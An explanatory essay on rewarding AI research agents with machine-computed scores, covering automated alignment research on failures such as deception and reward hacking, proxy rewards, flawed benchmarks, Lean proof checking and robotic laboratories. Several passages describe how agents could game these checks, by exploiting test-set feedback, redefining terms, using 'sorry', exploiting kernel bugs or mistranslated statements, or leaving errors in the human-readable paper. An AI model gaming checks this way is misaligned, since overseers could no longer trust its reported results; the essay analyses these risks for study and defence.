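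The study reports these PGR values, but the accuracies in the example are invented. The models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

The agents had some advantages. They worked for 800 hours in total and could invent new methods, while the two researchers were tuning old ones. The agents could also submit predictions for the test set as often as they liked and see the PGR each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set more like a practice test. So the 0.97 probably overstates how well the method would do on new questions of the same kind.

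The researchers also tried two of the agents' methods on new subjects, adjusting the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which summarises the study, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse on coding.

A trial on a production model was less successful. The team applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training system and gained half a percentage point, within the margin of error. Anthropic describes this method in its summary as the agents' most effective, but according to the full study the team used a different one, with a PGR of 0.78. The trial is therefore weak evidence about whether the method with a PGR of 0.97 would have worked.

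Wen and colleagues think the cause was partly their own setup. The method needs the strong model to have clear preferences between answers before training, but they tried only one simple way of asking for those preferences, and it produced weak ones. They also say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on, which is a more general reason to expect the ideas to transfer poorly.

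Anthropic suggests that many cheap attempts may make up for an agent's lack of research taste. This is plausible when a training run takes less than two hours and an agent costs $22 an hour. But experiments in the cancer biology project cost $53,000 on average, which is more than the agents' entire budget.

Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as examining the model's internals or weighting examples differently. Without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human PGR. Giving agents different starting points can therefore reduce the narrowing that Si and colleagues saw, at least when people are directing a search instead of training the agent.

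### Ten alignment failures at once

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours developing ways to retrain a small model. Each method trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor.

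Several benchmarks measured each failure, and an agent scored well only by improving on all of them. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

The evaluator then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the distance on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. If one benchmark doesn't improve at all, the score is zero. The evaluator also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance on tests of general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

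The share of the distance that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a measure of a goal instead of doing what the user wants). Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents, and the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. This is stronger evidence than a score on the benchmarks the agents had worked on. Generalisation seems to depend on giving agents several benchmarks to work on, since their improvements did not generalise when they had only one.

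The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For this test, the researchers chose the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark, so that benchmark no longer provided an independent check. They instead used Petri, a tool in which an AI system converses with a model and tries to provoke bad behaviour. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every Petri test.

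Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas on seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours, and none of their ideas beat the agents' best. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise an idea after seeing its score, while the agents' best came from about 150 attempts. They also found that giving new agents a human idea to start from made no difference to the results.

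In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data. In about 60 hours, it found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the distance to a perfect Petri score. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released Opus 4.8.

This is the closest either Anthropic study comes to improving a production model, but the same test, Petri, both guided the search and measured the result. The agent had tried more than 50 solutions against it. Nobody knows how the 65% model would compare with the released one on behaviour that Petri didn't cover.

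Most of the study's stated limitations concern what its scores don't measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks. A method could also have damaged abilities that the three general tests don't cover. Anthropic adds that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 500 conversations has a 95% chance of missing the problem. An agent that fixed it would usually get the same score as one that did nothing.

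### A proxy for training and a separate final test

MIRA, a research agent that Meta announced in October 2026, is trained on one score and evaluated on a different one at the end. In *Learning What to Investigate Next*, Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026) divide its work between two language-model agents. The first reads notes from previous experiments and decides what to investigate next or whether to stop. The second carries out the investigation. Training changes only how the first agent makes decisions.

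During a project, the agent receives a proxy reward whenever it improves on its best result so far. If q̄_t is the best proxy score after decision t, the reward is

r_t = q̄_t − q̄_{t−1}.

Suppose a project starts with a score of 0.30, and three experiments then score 0.50, 0.20 and 0.60. Their rewards for improving on the best score so far are 0.20, zero and 0.10. The second experiment failed, but the agent loses only the time it took. The total reward depends only on the starting score and the best result, so the agent is free to try risky ideas within a project.

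Some decisions lead to improvement only after several more experiments. To help assign credit for them, the model also learns to forecast how much more the project will improve. An experiment that rules out a mistaken idea might earn no immediate reward but raise this forecast, and the model can then receive credit for choosing it.

When the agent submits its work, a gold evaluation measures the final result. The agent never sees this evaluation during the project. The table gives the gold results for agents trained separately on each of four kinds of research. Some were trained on the proxy reward, and others only on whether their final work passed the gold evaluation.

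| Research task | Untrained agent | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the gold result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding formulas that fit data, solved out of 100 | 50 | 60 | 65 |
| Finding physical laws, solved out of 100 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Finding cause and effect in data, solved out of 100 | 76 | 48 | 56 |
| Improving neural networks, wins over the untrained agent in 100 pairs | – | 58 | 49 |

The proxy did better than the gold result on two tasks and worse on the other two. A single pass or fail at the end of a long project is a more trustworthy score, but it provides much less information for training. A lab that could learn the true value of every paper might therefore still want some early measures.

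The largest change in the table is the fall from 76 to 48 on cause and effect. Training on the gold result also made the agent worse at this task, so a misleading proxy can't fully explain the fall. A different training method using the same proxy raised the count to 84. The outcome evidently depends on the training method as well as on what the score measures.

Samanta and colleagues had more success with one agent trained on the proxies for the other three tasks together. It beat the untrained agent on all four tasks, winning 84 of 100 pairs on cause and effect. It had not practised making decisions on that task, though its initial training had included forecasting progress on it. Some gains were small. On neural networks it won 55 of 100 pairs, only about one standard error above an even split.

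This is good evidence that training on a proxy can improve results on a separate test. Samanta and colleagues say they have not established when to expect that improvement, or how well the method would work with a badly misleading proxy. They give the example of a more complicated formula that fits the available data better but makes worse predictions outside the range of that data.

### Replacing most of the experiments with predictions

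Even short experiments take a lot of computing when training needs thousands of them. A language model can write many answers at once on the same processors, but each experiment needs processors of its own. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (August 2026) described a way to avoid running most of the experiments, in which a second language model reads the agent's code and predicts the score the code would get.

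They write the predicted score as the true score r plus two kinds of error:

predicted score = r + b + ξ.

Here ξ is random noise and b is a bias, such as consistently overrating complicated programs. As with reviewers' errors, the noise averages out but the bias does not. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on the agent's final performance that includes a term proportional to the square of the largest bias. More training on the same predictions doesn't remove that term.

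To correct the predictions, they run the real experiments for about 10% of the groups of programs, compare the results with the predicted scores, and fit a curve that converts each predicted score into a more realistic one. If programs with a predicted score of 0.6 usually get 0.4, the curve lowers 0.6 to about 0.4. They update the curve throughout training and give the real results more weight when the predictions become less reliable.

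The test used agents that build machine-learning systems for data science competitions. An agent's score is based on where it would have placed among the human entrants in competitions outside its training data, so an average of 20 means it did better than about 20% of them.

| Source of reward | Computing, smaller agent | Score, smaller agent | Computing, larger agent | Score, larger agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
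| Real experiments | 883 hours | 15.2 | 1,174 hours | 18.8 |
| Predictions only | 269 hours | 12.9 | 330 hours | 16.1 |
| Predictions corrected by real experiments | 286 hours | 16.4 | 349 hours | 21.6 |

The corrected predictions cut the computing by more than two-thirds. They are probably not truly better than real results, and differences of one to three points might partly be chance. But they clearly recovered what the uncorrected predictions had lost, and did so again on a second set of data science tasks.

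The correction curve never falls, so it can change the scores but can't reverse their order. If the predictor scores a flawed program above a sound one, the flawed program will still score at least as high after the correction. Only a real experiment on the two programs would put them in the right order.

A design in which a model judge scores most papers and real outcomes correct it works only if those outcomes arrive during training, so it does not suit research whose value takes years to appear. Yang and colleagues can get real outcomes in time because running a program takes minutes or hours. A laboratory that relied on citations after five years would have nothing to correct the judge with until then, even if it needed citation counts for only one paper in ten.

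### When the benchmark is wrong

A program can apply a scoring rule perfectly and still give the wrong score if people made a mistake when they wrote the rule. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A solution counts as correct if the changed program passes a set of tests. Human reviewers screened the problems, and AI companies widely used the results to compare their models.

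In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 benchmark problems that models often failed to solve. It found faulty tests that rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them. The Decoder reported the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI chose these problems for their difficulty, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the full set was faulty.

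If a laboratory used these tests as rewards, an agent could write a correct program and receive no reward. Training would favour programs that met the tests' mistaken requirements. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, so a high score might partly reflect memorization.

Yang and colleagues had a similar problem with MLE-Bench, a benchmark of data science competitions. They found several faults in how its standard test set evaluated answers, so they chose their own competitions for testing.

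Chen and colleagues argue that the alignment task they study is relatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark measures what works, so no fallible person has to judge it. Some of their benchmarks score answers by fixed rules, but others use a language model as the grader, so a bias shared among model judges could still affect the reward. Using several benchmarks with different kinds of scoring reduces this risk.

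### What a benchmark score settles

A well-built research environment, like the game-playing program described earlier, meets the four conditions for a counterfactual oracle. The operators set the task, data and metric in advance, and a machine records the score within the episode without anyone reading the agent's code. When a model judge grades the work, the score meets the conditions only when treated as a prediction of that judge's verdict.

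This makes benchmark gains an exception to the rule that research must be read before it can be rewarded. The agents would have received the full reward for their PGR of 0.97 even if no human researcher had understood their method.

But people chose the problem and the metric. An agent that works on deception benchmarks gets no credit for noticing a more dangerous failure that nobody measures, or for showing that the benchmarks measure the wrong thing. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from generating and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. If they are right, this reward won't cover the kind of research that becomes most valuable.

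The laboratory also wants to know whether a method will help with the models it builds next. A benchmark gain is a proxy for that, and the evidence that gains transfer to other models is mixed. The August methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but the April method made no measurable difference to Sonnet 4.

Testing for transfer is also slower. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days, and that detecting them reliably could take many such runs. An agent that can try hundreds of ideas on a 30-minute benchmark could try far fewer with such a test. Somebody may also have to read the method before the test can begin. For the Sonnet 4 trial, the researchers had to understand the agents' idea well enough to adapt it to Anthropic's training system, and they suspect it failed because of how they adapted it.

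## Rewarding machine-checked proofs

A proved theorem stays proved, unlike a benchmark gain on a small model, which may vanish on a larger one. Mathematicians can also write proofs that a computer can check step by step, which is why one entrant in Armstrong's contest suggested asking an oracle for proofs. AI companies have since used this kind of check to train systems, and in 2026 AI systems began to settle questions that had been open for decades.

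### How the checker works

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a formal language, where every statement has one exact meaning. AI researchers mostly use one called Lean. Here is a complete Lean theorem with its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line is the statement. It takes any two claims p and q, assumes that both are true (an assumption named h), and concludes "q and p". The second line is the proof. From h, `h.right` extracts the fact that q is true and `h.left` the fact that p is true, and `And.intro` joins them. To conclude "q and p", `And.intro` needs a proof of q followed by a proof of p. The checker works out what each piece proves and accepts the theorem because the pieces fit. If `h.left` and `h.right` were swapped, the checker would reject the theorem because `And.intro` would have a proof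 of p where it needed a proof of q.

Longer proofs work the same way. Authors usually write them in short commands that Lean expands into basic steps, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A sound kernel rejects any invalid step, whether it comes from a faulty command or a dishonest author. New proofs can build on Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems. Checking usually takes seconds or minutes, and nobody has to read the proof.

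An agent that earns reward for passing the check may look for ways to cheat. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes how Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean, guards against this. Comparator keeps its own copy of the theorem statement and every definition the statement uses, because an agent could otherwise redefine a term to make the theorem trivial. It rejects any assumption beyond Lean's three standard axioms, as well as `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing part of a proof. It then reruns the whole proof through a fresh kernel that the agent cannot access.

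A kernel bug that let an agent prove a contradiction would still be serious, because any statement follows from a contradiction and the agent could then "prove" every theorem it was set. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), assumes that Lean has bugs but expects false proofs to be very rare and fairly easy to spot. Long training against the kernel would make false proofs more likely, since it would reward an agent for exploiting a bug. A laboratory could reduce the risk by also requiring a second, independently written checker to accept each proof.

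### Training on the verdict

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from whether the kernel accepted its proofs. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes the method. It resembles that of AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, except that AlphaProof wins by finding a proof the kernel accepts.

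This kind of training needs many problems in Lean, and writing them by hand is slow. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, into about 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof to practise on.

A system learns nothing from an all-or-nothing reward until it first succeeds, so that reward alone is not enough for hard problems. Suppose a system has a one in a million chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. After 10,000 attempts, there is a 99% chance that it has received no reward. If it can prove an easier version one time in 100, the same number of attempts gives it about 100 proofs to learn from. AlphaProof therefore generates variants of a hard problem and trains on both the variants and the original before trying again.

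The table shows AlphaProof's result at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students, and the results of later systems listed in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). The Putnam is a contest for undergraduates.

| System | Contest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof, with a separate system for geometry | IMO 2024 | 4 of 6 problems, silver-medal level |
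| Aristotle | IMO 2025 | Gold-medal level |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Putnam 2025 | 11 of 12 problems |
| AxiomProver | Putnam 2025 | 12 of 12 problems |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Putnam 2025 | 12 of 12 problems |

AlphaProof needed several days of computation to reach its result, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025). Seed-Prover's developers trained the model itself to use tools while it works. Aristotle combines a trained proof search with reasoning in ordinary language.

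Contest problems suit this reward unusually well. Somebody has stated them carefully and knows that they have solutions.

### When the formal statement is wrong

The kernel compares a proof with the formal statement, and has no access to what the person who wrote the statement meant. Paul Erdős, who posed hundreds of problems during the twentieth century, conjectured with Ernst Straus that for every whole number n above 2 there are three different whole numbers x, y and z with

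4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z.

For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. The conjecture is still open. When Lean divides one natural number by another, it rounds down, so 1/2 is 0. If someone forgot this and wrote the conjecture with natural-number division, then x = 2, y = 3 and z = 4 would solve it for every n above 4, because both sides would be zero. (For n = 3 and n = 4, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 would work.) An agent could prove this version in a few lines and earn the full reward.

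In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues ran an agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, and it resolved nine. By Adamczewski and Bloom's count, those nine statements came from seven problems, and the agent unambiguously settled only four of the seven. Problem 741 uses the word "density", which has several definitions. The agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and a third version remains open. It resolved only a variant of problem 138 and two of the three parts of problem 12.

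Machine translation adds errors of its own. AlphaProof's translator succeeded on its first attempt 60% of the time, according to DAIR.AI's summary of the *Nature* paper. A mistranslated problem is often still useful for training, because it is a definite mathematical statement that the agent can practise proving or disproving. The errors matter when somebody wants the answer to the original question, because a person who understands the question then has to check the formal version. That is usually far less work than checking the proof, and they can do it before the agent starts.

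Experts can read a formal statement and still disagree about what it establishes. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page manuscript private for a month before releasing it with assessments. Woit writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that these assessments mainly check whether the Lean version agrees with the written claims. He rejects supporters' claim that the result solves half of the Millennium Prize problem on Yang–Mills. Woit is a severe critic, and others may judge the work differently, but a proof checker can't settle whether the theorem uses the right definitions.

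### A correct theorem with a different proof

Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the argument in the accompanying paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) use the example of the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of it and asked the model to write the argument in Lean. The false proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. The model returned a proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

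Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI announced the solution in September 2026 with a paper and a Lean proof. At one step, the paper controls m derivatives of one function by using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker, because it needs m + 5 derivatives, and it is proved differently. At another step, both the bound and the argument for it differ.

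None of this shows that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that it is. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. But if a laboratory rewards the Lean proof rather than the paper, the agent could leave mistakes in the version that mathematicians read without losing any reward.

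Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program will ever stop), which no program can solve. This result concerns the worst case over all possible texts, so it can't be used to estimate how often the translation of an ordinary paper will go wrong.

### Theorems that were already known

The kernel accepts a new proof of Pythagoras's theorem as readily as the first proof of a famous conjecture. Bloom runs a website that catalogues Erdős problems, which AI companies began using to look for discoveries. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to a report on SoylentNews, Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed.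 This was useful work, but if a laboratory had taken training problems from the site's open list, an agent could have earned the reward meant for a new discovery by translating the proofs in those papers into Lean.

Novelty is also a matter of degree. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with a Lean proof of each result. The company said that nobody had made progress on the main result of any of the problems for at least a decade, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

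Some Erdős problems were easy to solve once someone tried. Bloom says that many of the ones AI systems solved were obscure and needed only small modifications of well-known techniques. He makes an exception for three famous problems, including the unit distance conjecture, which OpenAI's model disproved in May 2026.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Epoch AI released FrontierMath Erdős in September 2026. Bloom picked its 68 conjectures from 652 open problems, choosing ones he considered both important and difficult. His test was whether a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. An agent has 72 hours and $300 to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without internet access. Because a disproof also counts, the operators don't need to know in advance whether a conjecture is true.

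GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then ran Astra again with larger budgets and different settings, which brought its total to five at a cost of more than $220,000.

| Problem | Outcome | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
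| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

By 29 October, Epoch AI's page for the benchmark listed 17 of the 68 as solved, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI.

At a 3% success rate and $300 per attempt, a solved problem costs about $10,000, roughly a fifth of what one replication cost the cancer biology project, and the verdict comes within days. But 66 of Astra's 68 benchmark attempts would have received no reward, and an attempt one step short of a proof would have scored the same as a hopeless one.

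The agent also gets no credit for a correct argument that it can't write in Lean within the budget. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that Mathlib didn't contain. The benchmark gives no credit for proving that a conjecture would imply a famous unsolved one, though mathematicians often regard such a result as the best available answer until somebody resolves the famous conjecture.

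Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". While trying to understand Astra's disproof, Bloom reworked it in terms of lattices, which he found more natural. Other mathematicians may get more from his version than from the Lean code, but Astra's score was fixed before he read any of it.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, and the average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that some of the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

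OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

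The withdrawal rate was 0.4% (three in 722), but the error rate could be higher, because few people had studied the manuscripts closely by then. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to have errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

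Mathematicians who have looked at the manuscripts disagree about their quality. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some as AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that those he looked at cited other people's work better. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, went through 30 in his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of the 30 had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). This was one person's quick reading, but a laboratory that rewarded its agent for each correct theorem would have rewarded it as much for each of the other 23 as for each of those seven, if all 30 were correct.

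### Who decides what is interesting

Several mathematicians suggested that OpenAI's model had posed some of the questions in the company's release itself, because they were so specific that the mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked. An agent that sets its own problems could collect rewards forever by proving trivial facts such as 2 + 2 = 4 and 2 + 3 = 5, so it needs a second score for whether a theorem is worth proving.

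Computer scientists have tried to automate that score since the 1970s, when Douglas Lenat's program AM explored elementary mathematics using rules for what counts as interesting. AM arrived at prime numbers by itself, but its judgments reflected Lenat's taste because he had written the rules. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) avoided such rules in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* by training a system to propose conjectures that its own prover found hard but could still prove, which gives the system a steady supply of suitable practice problems. But a theorem can be hard without being interesting. For example, proving that one particular 300-digit number is prime might take a lot of work and teach nobody anything.

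The problem sets that researchers use to measure progress still rely on human judgement. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes another Epoch benchmark, made up of unsolved problems, which are sorted by significance according to the opinions of mathematicians, chiefly those on its editorial board. Bloom calls his selection of 68 conjectures "a very personal and subjective judgement", and seven of them concern Sidon sets, a favourite topic of both his and Erdős's. In the First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, 30 expert referees graded 39 AI solutions for correctness and also for novelty and exposition, which Lean can't assess, but the organisers need a new round of refereeing for every system they test.

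A laboratory could instead train a judge on which theorems mathematicians went on to use, much as Tong and colleagues trained theirs on citations. This judge would have the advantage of scoring only correct proofs.

A reward for proofs alone leaves out the work of choosing what to prove. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says that in his own work, finding the statements of the crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them.

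### Research that a proof checker can score

A proof meets all four conditions for scoring an oracle if the operators write the formal statement and check it before the agent begins. The statement, its definitions and the permitted axioms specify the question completely. The kernel records the outcome, usually within minutes, and nobody has to read the proof. If the agent chooses its own theorem, the kernel can still check the proof automatically without anyone reading it, but the operators have not specified in advance what would make the theorem worth proving.

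The reward therefore covers solving problems that somebody has already posed, in the parts of mathematics and theoretical computer science that Lean's libraries can express. It also covers software with an exact specification. A sorting program, for example, must output the same items it was given, in sorted order.

Machine-checked proofs cannot establish claims about the physical world or about how a trained AI model behaves unless an accurate mathematical description of the system already exists. A proof can show that the Navier–Stokes equations have no smooth solution under certain conditions, but only an experiment can show how well they describe a real fluid under those conditions.

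## Rewarding laboratory measurements

Automated laboratories can now run some experiments from start to finish. Robots carry out the experiments an AI system proposes, and instruments measure the results within hours or days. If a program can convert the measurements into a score, an AI company could use that score to reward a research agent without asking people to judge its work.

### From recipe to score

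The A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Berkeley, makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works.

1. People choose a target compound that calculations predict to be stable. A model trained on published recipes proposes up to five sets of starting powders, and a second model proposes a temperature.
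2. Robots weigh, mix and dry the powders, then load them into a furnace, which holds the chosen temperature for four hours.
3. Another robot grinds the cooled sample and puts it in an X-ray machine for eight minutes. Crystals scatter X-rays at angles that depend on how their atoms are arranged, so the scan produces a pattern of peaks.
4. A neural network compares the peaks with simulated patterns to identify the compounds in the sample. A second program fits a calculated pattern to the measured one, a method called Rietveld refinement, and estimates how much of each compound is present.
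5. The recipe succeeds if the target makes up more than half of the sample. If no recipe does, an algorithm uses the results to choose new ones.

The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day, and 30% of them produced their target.

Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected GPT-5 to a laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The language model designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and the score was the cost of the ingredients per gram of protein. The protein glows, so an instrument can measure its amount by its brightness. The system tested about 29,500 mixtures in six rounds over six months. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* gives a total of more than 36,000.

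The ingredients for one of these tiny reactions cost about three cents at the price of the best earlier mixture. Robots, equipment and staff add to that, but the total is still far below the $53,000 for a cancer replication. Time is harder to save, because each round took about a month even though each reaction takes about 20 hours. At that pace, 100 rounds would take more than eight years, compared with a little over three months at one round a day.

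Many laboratories can't make anywhere near 29,500 measurements. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) uses old protein data to simulate a more typical budget of 96 measurements at the start and 96 in each of six rounds, or 672 in all. Tong and colleagues scored nearly 50 times as many ideas to train their idea generator.

### Guiding a search or training an agent

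GPT-5 read the results of each round before designing the next, so this was a search guided by measurements, like the first of Si and colleagues' benchmark experiments. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes a robot system that also learns this way. It keeps lessons from pouring liquids and adjusting their acidity, but the underlying model is not trained. Language models do use such results, since every model tested in *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) became worse at choosing genes for the next experiment when the researchers hid the earlier results. A system trained specifically to respond to experimental feedback did better than the language models.

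Researchers have also used laboratory measurements as reinforcement learning rewards, but for much simpler agents. In *AlphaFlow*, Volk, Epps and colleagues (2023) built an agent that grows shells on light-emitting nanoparticles inside a single droplet. At each step the agent chooses which of four liquids to add. Instruments measure the light the particles absorb and emit, and a program computes the reward from those spectra. The agent retrains on each new result, predicts the rewards of possible sequences, and chooses its next step. It had no information about the usual order of steps, but it found an order that grew more shell than the usual one. It then tuned the volume and timing of 20 steps.

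*Advances in Integration, Wearable Applications, and Artificial Intelligence of Biomedical Microfluidics Systems* describes an even simpler case, a tiny pump with eight possible valve settings. Abe and colleagues rewarded its controller for how far beads in the liquid travelled, and the flow more than doubled.

These agents choose from a short list of actions on one piece of equipment. A language model that proposes whole experiments would probably need far more rewards than a laboratory can supply. *Structure-aware Reinforcement Learning for Protein Directed Evolution* (2026) studies this problem in a protein-design task, using a trusted score in place of laboratory tests.

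| Source of reward | Average quality of the designs |
|---|---|
| Unlimited trusted scores | 1.07 |
| Predictions, updated each round with a few trusted scores | 1.00 |
| The same few trusted scores alone | 0.41 |

The few trusted scores were much more useful for correcting a predictor than as the only reward. Yang and colleagues corrected predictions for data science agents in a similar way.

Periodic Labs, a company that launched in 2025, wants to train AI scientists on real experiments. Its plan, quoted in Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*, is for "a physical reward function" to replace human preferences. The launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), adds that automated laboratories produce "valuable negative results which are seldom published". Those results could ease the shortage of failed ideas in the data that trains model judges. a16z,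 one of the company's investors, claims in *Investing in Periodic Labs* that once you have made a material and compared it with your prediction, "you know definitively whether you were right". The argument over the A-Lab's results suggests that this is too optimistic.

### What did the A-Lab make?

In November 2023, the A-Lab team reported that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined these compounds and two more that the team had made with human help, and concluded that none of the 43 was new.

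The team had classed 36 of the 43 as full successes. Leeman and colleagues found problems with 35 of them, and many had more than one problem.

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated X-ray pattern was a very poor fit | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing showed that the atoms were ordered as predicted, and a known disordered version existed | 24 |
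| Somebody had already reported the compound | 3 |

The third problem is the most common, and Mg₃NiO₄ is an example. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel atoms occupy separate, regularly repeating positions, which would produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees. The measured pattern had no such peak. It looked like the pattern of a random mixture of magnesium and nickel atoms in the same positions, a kind of material chemists have studied for years.

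Sometimes an X-ray scan can't distinguish the ordered and disordered versions of a compound. Tin and antimony atoms scatter X-rays almost equally, so an ordered lead–tin–antimony oxide has nearly the same pattern as the known disordered one. Leeman and colleagues could explain the A-Lab's measurement using known compounds, including a relative of the pigment Naples yellow. Better software could not prove the new structure from this scan, because the scan doesn't contain enough information to tell the two versions apart.

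Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and they don't claim that their own fits are definitive. But anyone who claims to have made a new material has to rule out known ones first, and Leeman and colleagues showed that the A-Lab team had often not done so.

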